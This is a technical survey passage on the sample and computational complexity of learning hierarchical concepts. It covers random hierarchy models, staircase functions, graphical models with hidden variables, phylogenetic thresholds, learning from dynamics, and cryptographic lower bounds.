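The figure $n_c m^L$ comes from a simple way to find synonyms, which is to count how often each patch of $s$ symbols occurs with each class. Synonyms stand for the same higher-level symbol, so they have the same class frequencies. Patches that are not synonyms almost always have slightly different ones. A learner can tell them apart once these differences are larger than the sampling error:

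- From a given class, $L$ successive choices among $m$ rules determine the patch at a given position. This makes $m^L$ routes, which lead to $mv$ possible patches if each level has $v$ symbols.
- On average, $m^L/(mv)$ routes lead to each patch. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies around this average by a relative amount of about $(m^L/(mv))^{-1/2}$. This is the signal.
- Out of $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_c m v)$ belong to a given class and have a given patch at that position. The relative sampling error is therefore about $(P/(n_c m v))^{-1/2}$. This is the noise.
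- The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$.

In the example with four classes, the signal is 50%, and the noise falls to 50% at 256 examples.

To test whether trained networks learn the synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced patches with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. The second layer became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level once the training set reached about $n_c m^L$ examples, the same number it took for the network to learn the task. Later layers also became insensitive to swaps at higher levels.

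The requirement does not seem specific to standard training. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) cites CLAPP, a predictive-coding model that learns the hierarchy without backpropagation (the usual way of computing gradients through all the layers) and also needs about $m^L$ examples.

It is less clear how well the model describes real data. For CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature. They estimated that learning would take roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. However, the estimate varies by a factor of 27 depending on the number of synonyms assumed, and nobody has measured how many levels or synonyms photographs have.

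### Proving it one layer at a time

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a convolutional network with $L$ layers, trained layer by layer with gradient descent, can learn the Random Hierarchy Model from $O(m^{(1+o(1))L})$ examples. The $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as the input gets longer, so the number of examples grows essentially as $m^L$. The network's width and the number of training steps are polynomial.

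Training starts at the bottom:

1. The first layer learns to predict the label from the first patch of the input alone. It can't do this well, but it learns approximately how probable each class is given the patch.
2. Synonyms have the same class probabilities, and other patches differ by at least about $m^{-L/2}$. The layer's outputs therefore form clusters, one for each hidden symbol.
3. A fixed random function turns each group of $s$ outputs into a long vector. Vectors for the same sequence of hidden symbols are nearly identical, and those for different sequences are nearly perpendicular.
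4. The second layer uses these vectors to predict the label from its own first patch, which covers $s^2$ symbols of the input. The process repeats until one patch covers the whole input and the prediction is accurate.

An average over $N$ examples has an error of about $N^{-1/2}$, so detecting a difference of $m^{-L/2}$ takes about $m^L$ examples. The differences are larger at higher levels, so $m^{L-1}$ examples are enough for the next level, $m^{L-2}$ for the one after, and so on. In the small example, this gives 64, 16 and 4, so the lowest level needs most of the examples. Each stage is also a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

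Ren and colleagues attribute the success of this procedure to three conditions, which they propose as a general recipe for learning hierarchies:

- The label is correlated with the lower-level parts. Otherwise the first layer would have nothing to learn before the higher layers have learned anything.
- The signal from the label is clean, so a layer that fits the label does not absorb some of the higher-level rule and pass the error on. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the details of how the network encodes a patch give no further information about the label once the patch itself is fixed.
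- The lower-level features are weakly identifiable, which means that fitting the label gives the layer features that later layers can use.

A layer can meet the third condition without recovering the hidden symbols themselves. Its outputs are class probabilities, which are enough because they group synonyms together and separate patches that aren't synonyms. Two networks that learn different sets of classes built from the same lower-level symbols would compute different numbers, but they would group the patches in the same way as long as both sets of classes met the conditions. In this model, learners with different tasks can share lower-level concepts because those concepts are useful for both tasks.

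The theorem assumes that the network's designer knows $s$ and has matched the patches to the hierarchy. Every patch must also occur often enough, and patches that are not synonyms must have sufficiently different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues show that suitably random rules meet these requirements when $m$, $s$ and the number of symbols grow slowly with the input length. For a hierarchy as small as the example's, the polynomial factors in the bound are much larger than $m^L$, so the theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows and does not predict that 64 are enough. It also does not cover the usual practice of training all layers together.

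Ren and colleagues proved only the positive half of the conjecture. No one has yet proved that shallow networks need about $m^{s^L}$ examples for the Random Hierarchy Model. The evidence for this consists of the experiments with two-layer networks and the heuristic argument.

### Staircases and leaps

Staircase functions make it easier to see what kind of trace the label must contain. If yes/no attributes take the values 1 and −1, the product of several attributes is their parity. Consider two targets that depend on the same three attributes out of $d$:

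$$f(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = x_1x_2x_3.$$

On uniformly random inputs, $f$ is correlated with $x_1$ and with no other single attribute, so a learner can find $x_1$ by checking the attributes one at a time. It can then multiply $x_1$ by each remaining attribute and find that $x_1x_2$ is correlated with $f$. In a third round, it can find $x_1x_2x_3$ the same way. With 100 attributes, the three rounds take 100, 99 and 98 checks, or 297 in total. No single attribute or pair is correlated with $g$, so the learner must search among all 161,700 sets of three.

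With unlimited computing time, a learner could identify either target from a similar number of examples. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, point out that the targets differ in the computation needed to learn them, which they measure with leap complexity. To find a target's leap, they order its products so that new attributes appear as gradually as possible. The leap is the largest number of new attributes that any product introduces in this order.

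Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard network trained by stochastic gradient descent, with a new example at every step, needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors:

| Target | New attributes per product | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | about $d$ |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1, 2 | 2 | about $d$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 3 | about $d^2$ |

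With 1,000 attributes, learning $f$ takes on the order of a thousand steps, and learning $g$ takes on the order of a million. The difference comes from the size of the gradient at the start of training, which is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ for the relevant attributes in a product of $k$ attributes. The gradient does not depend on $d$ for the single term $x_1$, but it is only about $1/d$ for $x_1x_2x_3$. When learning $f$, the network therefore learns $x_1$ quickly, which makes $x_2$ easier to find, whereas for $g$ it has to find all three attributes at once.

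The error then falls in stages. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 units on data with 100 attributes. The target contained products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 attributes, each including all the attributes in the previous one. The error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next product.

Including an intermediate product in the target can greatly reduce training time. Learning a product of six out of $d$ attributes takes about $d^5$ steps, but only about $d^2$ if the target also includes the product of the first three. Abbe and colleagues describe this as an implicit curriculum, in which the network learns the easy parts first and these make the harder parts easier to learn.

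The general claim is still a conjecture, and it allows rare exceptions when the coefficients take special values. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using a two-layer network and a modified training procedure. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz had already proved in *The merged-staircase property* (2022) that, for targets that depend on a fixed number of attributes, a leap of 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

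Only learners that adapt their features benefit from a staircase. Kernel methods combine fixed features, and the number of examples or features they need depends on the longest product, so they need at least about $d^3$ for both $f$ and $g$.

Two layers can be enough when only a few attributes matter. Depth becomes essential when the products grow with the size of the input, as Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved for "hierarchical staircase functions". In these functions, each long product combines a few shorter ones that also occur in the target. With eight attributes, for instance, the target could be a weighted sum of these products:

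- $x_1x_2$, $x_3x_4$, $x_5x_6$ and $x_7x_8$
- $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ and $x_5x_6x_7x_8$
- $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7x_8$

The first layer of their network forms products of two attributes and keeps those correlated with the target. Each later layer combines the products found so far and again discards the ones that don't help. With $d$ attributes, a network with $\log_2 d + 1$ layers learns such a function in polynomial time, without searching through the exponentially many possible products.

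A network with a constant number of layers cannot even approximate these functions if its width is polynomial, its activation functions are smooth and its weights are suitably bounded. For large $d$, the network's root-mean-square error is at least 1/4, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. The proof shows that such a network nearly equals a polynomial of degree far below $\sqrt{d}$. But at least a third of the target's variance comes from products of $\sqrt{d}$ or more attributes, which a polynomial of such low degree cannot capture.

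Both halves of the comparison between deep and shallow networks have been proved for this class, but it differs from the Random Hierarchy Model. The lower bound also doesn't cover ReLU units, which are not smooth, and the deep network has products built into its layers and is trained one weight at a time.

### When the label gives nothing away

Cagnetta and colleagues also tested concepts with no correlation between the label and the lower levels, by choosing production rules that made every patch below the top level equally common in all classes. With four symbols per level and a branching factor of 2, this happens if the four pairs for each symbol use every lower-level symbol once in first place and once in second. The concept still has the same levels, and three tables of 16 entries still describe it. With two classes, two symbols and two rules per symbol, the concept is the parity function.

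Deep convolutional networks with the right architecture failed on this version. Their error stayed close to random guessing even when they were trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly with more than two symbols per level. A short, hierarchical description is therefore not enough to make a concept learnable for these networks. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) describes the correlations between synonyms and the label as necessary for learning the task.

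A mathematical reason for such failures is that small changes to the input can scramble the output of a deep hierarchy. *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (Li and Mossel, 2025) studies trees of functions with independent inputs. Suppose we replace each input with a fresh random value with probability 0.1, so the old and new values have a correlation of 0.9. If each function in the tree is a majority vote of three, the correlation between the old and new outputs falls to about 0.55 after five levels and 0.17 after ten. If each function is the parity of two inputs, it falls to 0.03 after five levels and about $10^{-47}$ after ten.

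Li and Mossel prove that this decay is typical. If every function in the tree has yes/no inputs and outputs and is a fixed distance from linear, the correlation falls exponentially with the number of levels. If every function is uncorrelated with linear functions of its inputs, as parity is, the correlation falls doubly exponentially.

An output this sensitive has very little correlation with any function of only a few attributes, so a learner that begins with small parts gets almost no useful information from them. Li and Mossel use this to derive two limits on learning. One applies to statistical-query learners that must find a nearly best rule when no rule fits all the labels. These learners need more than polynomial resources if the tree uses an unknown subset of the attributes and its depth grows with the logarithm of their number.

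The other limit concerns noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks, and it depends on the functions in the tree. For parity-like functions, training again requires more than polynomial resources. For functions such as majority, whose output has some correlation with each input, the lower bound is only polynomial, so efficient learning may still be possible. This agrees with the first condition of Ren and colleagues, since the label correlates with each part under majority but not under parity.

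### Learning from a teacher's partial labels

A teacher can label the parts even if the final label gives no information about them. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers inputs that each have many labels, such as "dark region", "curved line", "wheel" and "car". The labels form a hierarchy that the learner does not know. Each label at the lowest level is a polynomial threshold function of the input, meaning that the label is "yes" when a certain polynomial of the input values is positive. Each higher label is a polynomial threshold function of simpler labels. For example, "at least two of wheels, windows and headlights" has degree 1, and any rule that depends on only $K$ labels has degree at most $K$.

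Daniely proved that a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, can learn all the labels if these polynomials have a fixed maximum degree. The number of examples, network size and computing time needed are polynomial in the number of labels, the input size, the desired accuracy and a bound on the polynomials' coefficients. The training procedure uses the number of levels and the bounds on the polynomials, but not the hierarchy itself.

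As in the proof for the Random Hierarchy Model, training proceeds layer by layer. The first layer learns the simplest labels. Its outputs have the right sign but may be far from 1 or −1, and the rules for the next labels may not work on such imprecise values. Further layers therefore move the outputs closer to 1 or −1. One way is to replace an output $x$ with $1.5x - 0.5x^3$, which turns 0.5 into 0.69 and, when repeated, into 0.87 and then 0.98. Daniely shows that the trained layers improve the outputs steadily enough for the next level of labels to become learnable, and the process repeats up the hierarchy.

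The number of levels has no fixed limit. For any circuit of polynomial size, Daniely can construct a learnable hierarchy that includes the circuit's output as one of its labels. This is compatible with the cryptographic hardness results because the learner also gets labels for the intermediate steps. Danhofer and colleagues similarly point out that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if there are training sets for each of the small functions that compose it.

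A human teacher might not provide the right intermediate labels. Daniely addresses this with a "brain dump" model, which represents the teacher's brain as a circuit with $r$ levels and $d$ gates (simple units) at each level. Each gate depends on only $K$ gates of the level below, and the concept to learn, such as "car", depends on a few gates at the top. If the circuit computes something as complicated as a cryptographic function, examples labelled only "car" or "not car" are probably not enough for any efficient learner. A full description of the circuit would leave nothing to learn, but no teacher can describe their own brain this way.

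In the model, the teacher instead gives many partial labels, such as whether the picture contains wheels, windows, dark areas or curves. Each partial label is a majority vote of $k$ gates chosen at random from one level, each with a random sign. No label has to correspond to a single gate. Daniely proved that if the number of labels per level grows somewhat faster than $k^2 d \log|\mathcal{X}|$, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible inputs, the labels almost certainly form a hierarchy that a residual network can learn efficiently.

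This works because each vote contains a little information about every gate in it. With $k = 3$, a vote agrees with any one of its gates, after allowing for the sign, three times out of four on average. Averaging enough votes that include the same gate therefore reveals the gate's value. Once the learner can reconstruct one level, the labels for the next level are simple functions of labels it already knows.

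Daniely argues that something similar happened with the internet. By filling it with text, images and forum discussions, people implicitly labelled an enormous number of things, from the very simple to the very complex. On this view, much of the success of large language models comes from the hierarchy within those labels, along with the amount of data and computing power. Kumar and colleagues gave their agents this kind of supervision on a small scale, in the form of board descriptions.

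The argument about the internet is a hypothesis, and Daniely leaves it to future work to test whether real labels form such a hierarchy. The theorem also requires much more supervision than datasets usually provide, because every training example must come with all of its positive labels. A photograph of a dog may have the label "dog" but not "animal", "fur" or "curved line". Daniely notes that hierarchical concepts remain efficiently learnable when each example has only one of its positive labels, but nobody has proved that gradient-based training of neural networks succeeds in that case. The analysis also relies on an unusual loss function and on training the layers separately.

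The assumption of random votes is also generous to teachers, because people have words for only some of the steps in their own thinking. If one level of the circuit has no labels, each gate above the gap depends on up to $K^2$ labelled gates instead of $K$. If two levels are missing, it depends on up to $K^3$. With $K = 3$, these limits are 9 and 27. Since the number of examples in Daniely's bound grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomials, even a short gap could make learning impractical. By this reasoning, human data would help least with concepts that depend on long chains of steps that nobody can put into words.

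The brain-dump model also affects how to interpret similarities between the concepts of people and language models. A network that learns from a teacher's partial labels acquires the teacher's intermediate concepts because it trains on them directly. If language models learned "wheel" and "window" this way, then their sharing these concepts with people is only weak evidence that a learner without human data would find them too. The Random Hierarchy Model is better evidence that such a learner would, because its networks find the synonym groups without any labels for them, but it assumes that the world has the levels built in.

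## Concepts as hidden variables in graphical models

A child who has never heard the word "dog" can still notice that barking and tail-wagging go together. A hidden variable, also called a latent variable, can explain such a pattern even though the learner never observes it directly. Suppose half the animals in a neighbourhood are dogs, 90% of dogs and 10% of other animals bark, and the same percentages wag their tails. Suppose also that dogs that bark are no more likely to wag their tails than dogs that don't, and that the same holds among the other animals. Then 41% of all the animals both bark and wag, compared with 25% if the two habits were unrelated, and the hidden variable "dog" accounts for the whole correlation.

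A hidden variable also makes the data much shorter to describe. A full table of probabilities for ten yes/no features has 1,023 independent entries. If one yes/no hidden variable, such as whether the animal is a dog, explains all the correlations, the description needs only 21 numbers, which are the share of dogs and two probabilities for each feature.

Graphical models extend this idea to networks of variables. Each variable is a node, and an edge joins two nodes that depend on each other directly. Once a learner knows the values of a node's neighbours, the rest of the network gives no further information about that node. A learner that prefers networks with few edges therefore has an inductive bias towards few, local dependencies.

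### Finding the edges

The easiest networks to learn are trees, which have no loops. Twenty variables can form about $2.6\times10^{23}$ different trees, but C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu showed in 1968 that a learner only has to look at the 190 pairs of variables. It estimates the mutual information of each pair, which measures how much one variable reveals about the other. Then it goes from the strongest pair to the weakest, adding an edge unless that would close a loop. The result is the best-fitting tree, because a tree's fit depends only on the total mutual information along its edges. This method favors direct links over indirect ones, because if A affects C only through B, then A and C cannot share more information than A and B do.

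The number of examples needed to learn a tree model depends on whether a tree generated the data. In *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu*, Bhattacharyya, Price, Gayen and colleagues (2020) use $\varepsilon$ for how much worse the learned tree may fit than the best possible one. For $n$ yes/no variables, about $n/\varepsilon$ examples are enough if a tree generated the data, up to logarithmic factors. Otherwise, finding a nearly best tree can take about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 variables and a gap of 0.1, these formulas give 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples, leaving out constants.

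Most networks have loops. The Ising model, which comes from physics, allows them but restricts dependencies to pairs. Each variable $x_i$ is 1 or −1, and the probability of a configuration is

$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}x_ix_j + \sum_i h_ix_i\Big).$$

A positive weight $A_{ij}$ makes two variables tend to agree, a negative one makes them tend to differ, and zero means there is no edge. The external field $h_i$ biases a single variable toward one of its values.

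If each of $n$ variables has at most $d$ neighbours, a learner could test every possible set of neighbours in about $n^d$ steps. *Efficiently learning Ising models on arbitrary graphs* (Bresler, 2014) reduced this to about $n^2$ with a greedy search. The search can always find a first neighbour because every variable with neighbours shares a lot of information with at least one of them, which is not true of variables related by parity.

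Bresler's method needs a number of examples that is doubly exponential in $d$. *Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights* (Klivans and Meka, 2017) brought this close to the theoretical minimum with a voting scheme. To find the neighbours of one variable, the algorithm gives every other variable two votes on its value, one for agreeing and one for disagreeing. All votes start with the same weight. After each example, the algorithm shifts weight towards the votes that were right, and the weights of variables that aren't neighbours soon shrink towards zero.

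This takes about $e^{O(\lambda)}\log n/\eta^4$ examples and $n^2$ steps per example, where $\lambda$ bounds the total weight at any node and $\eta$ is the smallest non-zero weight. Going from a thousand variables to a million therefore only doubles the number of examples. The exponential dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable, because variables under very strong influences rarely change and so provide little information.

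Markov random fields also allow interactions among more than two variables. The size of the largest interacting group is the field's order. Klivans and Meka's method still needs only a logarithmic number of examples for a fixed order $t$, but its running time grows as $n^{O(t)}$. A much faster method is unlikely, since a single interaction among $k+1$ variables can encode a noisy parity of $k$ attributes.

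Knowing the edges can also make labelled concepts easier to learn. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) describes a learner that first finds the network from unlabelled data and then uses it to learn concepts that depend on about $\log n$ of the network's $n$ variables. The learner runs in polynomial time if small random changes to the external fields have removed exact cancellations.

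Bayesian networks give each edge a direction, from parent to child, and allow no directed cycles. If each node has at most one parent, finding the best network is about as easy as finding the best tree. David Chickering proved in 1996 that allowing two parents per node makes the problem NP-hard. Here too the obstacle is computing time. For networks of continuous variables with Gaussian noise, *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025) gives a method that needs only about $d\log n$ examples times a factor that depends on the network, where $d$ measures how densely the nodes connect. Unlike undirected networks, directed networks also require the learner to put the variables in the right order, and 20 variables have $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible orders.

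### Hidden nodes that cancel out

So far the learner has observed every node. A restricted Boltzmann machine is an Ising model with visible and hidden nodes, where each edge connects a visible node to a hidden one. A hidden node can represent a concept, with edges to the features the concept affects.

Bresler, Koehler and Moitra (2018), in *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization*, found that the difficulty of learning these models depends on the signs of the weights. If no weight or external field is negative, the model is attractive, meaning that each hidden node makes its features more likely to occur together, as "dog" does. An attractive model can be learned from a logarithmic number of examples in nearly quadratic time, provided that each node has few neighbours and the weights are neither too weak nor too strong.

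For each target feature, the learner looks for the other features that share a hidden node with it. It builds a set one feature at a time, always adding the feature that most raises the target's expected value when every feature in the set is present. Picking the feature most strongly correlated with the target can fail, because that feature may be far away in the network. Bresler and colleagues proved that the gains in expected value diminish as the set grows, which guarantees that a small set built this way contains every feature that shares a hidden node with the target.

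With mixed signs, the effects of hidden nodes can cancel. Take four features and four hidden nodes, with no external fields and these weights:

| Hidden node | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Node A makes features 1 and 3 tend to agree and node B makes them tend to differ, but overall the two features are independent. The same is true of every pair, and any three of the features behave like independent fair coin flips. Yet the hidden nodes produce a noisy parity over all four features, with an odd number of them equal to −1 in 88% of examples.

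Bresler and colleagues proved that restricted Boltzmann machines whose hidden nodes have at most $k$ edges each can reproduce any Markov random field of order $k$. Learning these machines is therefore as hard as learning sparse parities with noise, even with a constant number of hidden nodes. The same is true for learners that only have to describe the distribution of the visible features.

Attractive models avoid the problem because their effects all point the same way. *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines with Arbitrary External Fields* (2019) explains that once the hidden nodes are left out, any two features with a common hidden neighbour interact directly, and nothing can cancel that interaction. This holds even if the external fields have mixed signs. Everyday categories whose features tend to occur together look more like the attractive case, which may be part of why people can learn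 them without labels.

Even in the attractive case, the data do not determine the weights of the hidden nodes. Two learners can assign the same probabilities to everything they observe and still posit different hidden variables, so their concepts converge only under further conditions.

Gaussian models with hidden variables split into two parts, a sparse matrix of direct dependencies and a low-rank matrix for the hidden variables' effects. *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models* (2026) proves a limit on how accurately any method can estimate the sparse part. With $p$ observed variables, $d$ links per variable and $N$ examples, there are cases for every method where the total error is at least $\sqrt{pd/N}/16$ with probability at least 1/7. To keep the total error fixed, the number of examples must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of links.

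### The threshold for hidden trees

Many concepts form taxonomies, such as poodle, dog and mammal. Learning a taxonomy is similar to a problem in evolutionary biology, where biologists observe living species and infer the tree of extinct ancestors. In the simplest model, a trait has two possible values. The root of the tree gets one at random, and each edge passes the value to the next node, flipping it with probability $p$. The learner sees only the values at the leaves, for many independent traits, and has to infer how the branches join.

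In a binary tree, there are $2^\ell$ leaves at a depth of $\ell$ edges, and each has a correlation of $(1-2p)^\ell$ with the root. Adding up the leaves' values gives a signal proportional to $2^\ell(1-2p)^\ell$. If the leaves' errors were independent, the noise would grow as $2^{\ell/2}$, so the ratio of signal to noise would be

$$\big[2(1-2p)^2\big]^{\ell/2}.$$

This shrinks with depth if $2(1-2p)^2 < 1$. The threshold, where the expression equals 1, is at $p = (\sqrt2-1)/\sqrt8$, or about 0.146.

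Below the threshold, the ratio settles at a positive value rather than growing without limit, because related leaves share errors. With $p = 0.1$, the correlation between the sum of the leaves and the root is 0.68 after ten levels and 0.66 after twenty. With $p = 0.2$, it is 0.13 after ten levels and 0.02 after twenty.

In *Phase transitions in Phylogeny*, Mossel proved that the same threshold determines how much data it takes to learn the tree, if all leaves are equally far from the root. Below it, the number of traits needed grows as $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of leaves. The learner works upwards:

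1. It estimates the correlations between leaves and groups the closest relatives.
2. It estimates each ancestor's values by a majority vote among that ancestor's descendants.
3. It treats the estimated values as new leaves and repeats the procedure.

Below the threshold, a vote over a suitable number of levels is at least as accurate as the values it combines. Errors therefore do not build up, and the top of the tree is about as easy to learn as the bottom.

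Above the threshold, information about the top fades before it reaches the leaves. For $p = 0.2$, Mossel's bound implies that the number of traits must grow at least roughly as fast as $n^{0.47}$. Ignoring logarithmic corrections, going from a thousand leaves to a million multiplies the required number of traits by about 26, whereas below the threshold it only doubles.

Daskalakis, Mossel and Roch, in *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice*, extended the logarithmic result to trees of any shape with a polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof assumes that edge lengths, which measure how likely a flip is, are multiples of some small constant. *Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference* (2015) shows that maximum likelihood, which picks the tree that makes the data most probable, also needs only a logarithmic amount of data when all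 edges are short enough. Mossel, Roch and Sly (2010), in *On the inference of large phylogenies with long branches*, proved that for traits with more than two values, long edges again make the amount of data needed polynomial.

If concepts form a tree like this, a learner with limited data could find narrow categories such as "dog" and still miss the broad ones above them. Whether it finds the broad ones depends on how reliably members inherit the features of their category. Even with unlimited data, two learners could agree on how all the branches join but disagree about which category is the most general, because in this model the distribution at the leaves is the same wherever the root is.

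### Watching a system change

All these results assume that the examples are independent, but people mostly watch the same scene change. *Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2024) shows that observing such changes can make a hard problem easy. The learner watches a Markov random field evolve by Glauber dynamics, which repeatedly picks a variable at random and redraws its value with probabilities that depend on its neighbours' current values. If each variable has a bounded number of neighbours, about $n\log n$ updates and $n^2\log n$ computing steps are enough to find every edge. The order of the field affects only the constants, whereas with independent examples it appears in the exponent of the running time.

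To test for an edge between variables $i$ and $j$, the algorithm looks for short periods in which $i$ updates at least twice, then $j$ updates, and then $i$ updates at least twice again. Because the period is short, the other neighbours have probably stayed the same. If the probabilities for $i$ changed when $j$ did, there is an edge.

Suppose the four-way parity from the table evolves in this way, with the four features interacting directly. Feature 1 equals 1 with probability 0.88 or 0.12, depending on the other three features, and flipping feature 2 switches between the two probabilities. The probability rises as often as it falls, so the average change is zero. But the average squared change is $0.76^2$, or 0.58, and two updates on each side of the flip are enough to estimate it. The learner can therefore find the edge between features 1 and 2 by examining only that pair, without knowing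 which other features belong to the group.

The constants in the proof are enormous. For this parity among 1,000 variables, the proof's formulas require more than $10^{19}$ suitable periods per pair at 95% confidence, and testing all 41 billion groups of four would be far quicker. The theorem is therefore about how the required resources grow, and a practical version would have to work with much less data.

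Watching the variables change also helps when some of them are hidden. If a parity involves all $n$ variables and one is hidden, the rest look like independent coin flips, so no number of snapshots can show that they interact. A learner that watches them change can still find the edges between the visible variables, though it does not recover the hidden one.

The 2024 algorithm requires data on every update, including those that leave a value unchanged. In a market, that would mean knowing each time a customer reconsidered a product and stayed with it. *Better Models and Algorithms for Learning Ising Models from Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2025) removes this requirement for pairwise interactions. Its algorithm uses only actual changes and still finds the edges in time of about $n^2\log n$ multiplied by a polynomial in $d$. Estimating the weights takes additional time proportional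 to about $2^dn$.

Two papers extend the approach to Gaussian variables. In *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* (2026), the required observation time grows as $d^3\log n$, and the system need not reach equilibrium first. *Mixing-Free and Signal-Optimal Learning of Gaussian Graphical Models from Glauber Dynamics* (2026) studies the same problem when the data also include which variable updated at each step.

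An agent that can act can make an informative change itself instead of waiting for one to occur. For example, in noisy parity with 100 attributes, where each answer is independently wrong with probability 0.1, the agent can flip one attribute and compare the answers before and after. Each comparison has an 82% chance of correctly showing whether the attribute matters. With 41 comparisons per attribute, or 4,100 in total, a majority vote gets all 100 attributes right with a probability of at least 97%. No known polynomial-time method solves this problem from random examples alone.

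How hard a concept is to learn therefore depends partly on how the learner gets its data. A child who can push, drop and take apart objects may easily learn dependencies that a learner with only unrelated snapshots of the same objects cannot. The advantage is smaller when an action changes many variables at once, because the learner can't tell which change mattered.

### The structures people find in their categories

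These algorithms take the kind of network as given, but people organise different subjects in different ways, such as animals in a tree and the days of the week in a cycle. In *The Discovery of Structural Form* (2008), Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum built a model that finds both the kind of network and the network itself. It chooses from eight forms: partitions, chains, orders, rings, hierarchies, trees, grids and cylinders.

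Each form has a rule for growing a graph. The search starts with all objects in one group and repeatedly splits a group in the way the rule allows. For a chain, for example, the two new groups become neighbours on the line. The groups are hidden nodes, and objects that are close in the graph should have similar features. Bayes' rule weighs this fit against a prior that favours graphs with fewer groups. The model found these forms:

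| Data | Form |
|---|---|
| Features of 33 animals | Tree |
| Votes of Supreme Court justices | Chain |
| Similarity of colours | Ring |
| Images of faces | Grid |
| Distances between world cities | Cylinder |
| Dominance in a troop of monkeys | Order |
| Interactions in the Bush administration | Hierarchy |
| Friendships among prisoners | Partition into cliques |
| Armshell trade between New Guinea communities | Ring |

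The form also depended on the amount of data, because the model selects a simple form until there is enough evidence to justify a more complex one. With only five features per animal, it sorted the animals into separate clusters, and with 20 it switched to a tree.

Kemp and Tenenbaum supplied the eight forms in advance, so their model could only choose among them. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum, 2016) replaced the forms with a preference for fewer edges. Any graph is possible, but each extra edge divides the graph's prior weight by $e^6$, or about 400. In tests on artificial data, the search recovered rings and trees exactly in every run. It never recovered chains exactly, because merging the last two objects at each end removed an edge.

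On the animal data, the sparse model learned a graph with a tree as its backbone and branches for insects, fish, birds and mammals. It also added links that a tree does not allow, such as those for aquatic mammals. A general bias towards few dependencies can therefore produce much of the organisation that Kemp and Tenenbaum had built in. But both models started from features that people had chosen, such as "has lungs" and "is warm-blooded", so a learner that had to find its own features could learn a different tree.

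## Concepts composed from reusable parts

Anyone who knows "mother" and "parent" can understand "great-grandmother" as the mother of a parent of a parent the first time they hear it. Programs, logical formulas and grammars also build an unlimited number of concepts from a small stock of parts. *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino et al., 2025) defines a representation as compositional if it can express a lot while being a simple function of its parts. A learner that prefers short combinations of parts needs few examples, but it may not find the right combination in a reasonable time.

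### Few examples, too many programs

There are $2^\ell$ programs of $\ell$ bits, so $\ell\ln 2$ replaces $\ln|H|$ in the finite-class bound. A program of 125 characters is 1,000 bits long. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, about 14,000 examples are enough to learn any such program, whether it tests for prime numbers or palindromes, and however long it runs.

But there are about $10^{301}$ programs of this length. Some never halt, and no algorithm can always tell which. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding a short program with low error is therefore uncomputable in general. A limit on running time makes exhaustive search possible in principle, but it would still be far too slow to use.

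Even a cleverer search probably couldn't find some short concepts efficiently, such as the decryption rules in public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages and keep each ciphertext with its original message as a labelled example of decryption. If an efficient learner could find the decryption rule from these examples, the eavesdropper could read everyone's messages.

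In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest concepts to which this argument applies. In a toy version of the RSA cipher, encrypting means cubing a number and keeping the remainder after division by 55, so the message 2 becomes 8. Decrypting means raising 8 to a secret power, 27, and again keeping the remainder. Because $27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16$, we can do this by multiplying the 1st, 2nd, 8th and 16th powers of 8, leaving out the 4th. Their remainders are 8, 9, 16 and 36, and the product of these leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

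Kearns and Valiant include all these powers in each example, so the learner only has to work out which ones to multiply. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can multiply them and compute a yes/no property of the message, such as whether it was odd. An efficient learner for such formulas would therefore break RSA, even if it did only slightly better than guessing and could express the rule it learned in any notation.

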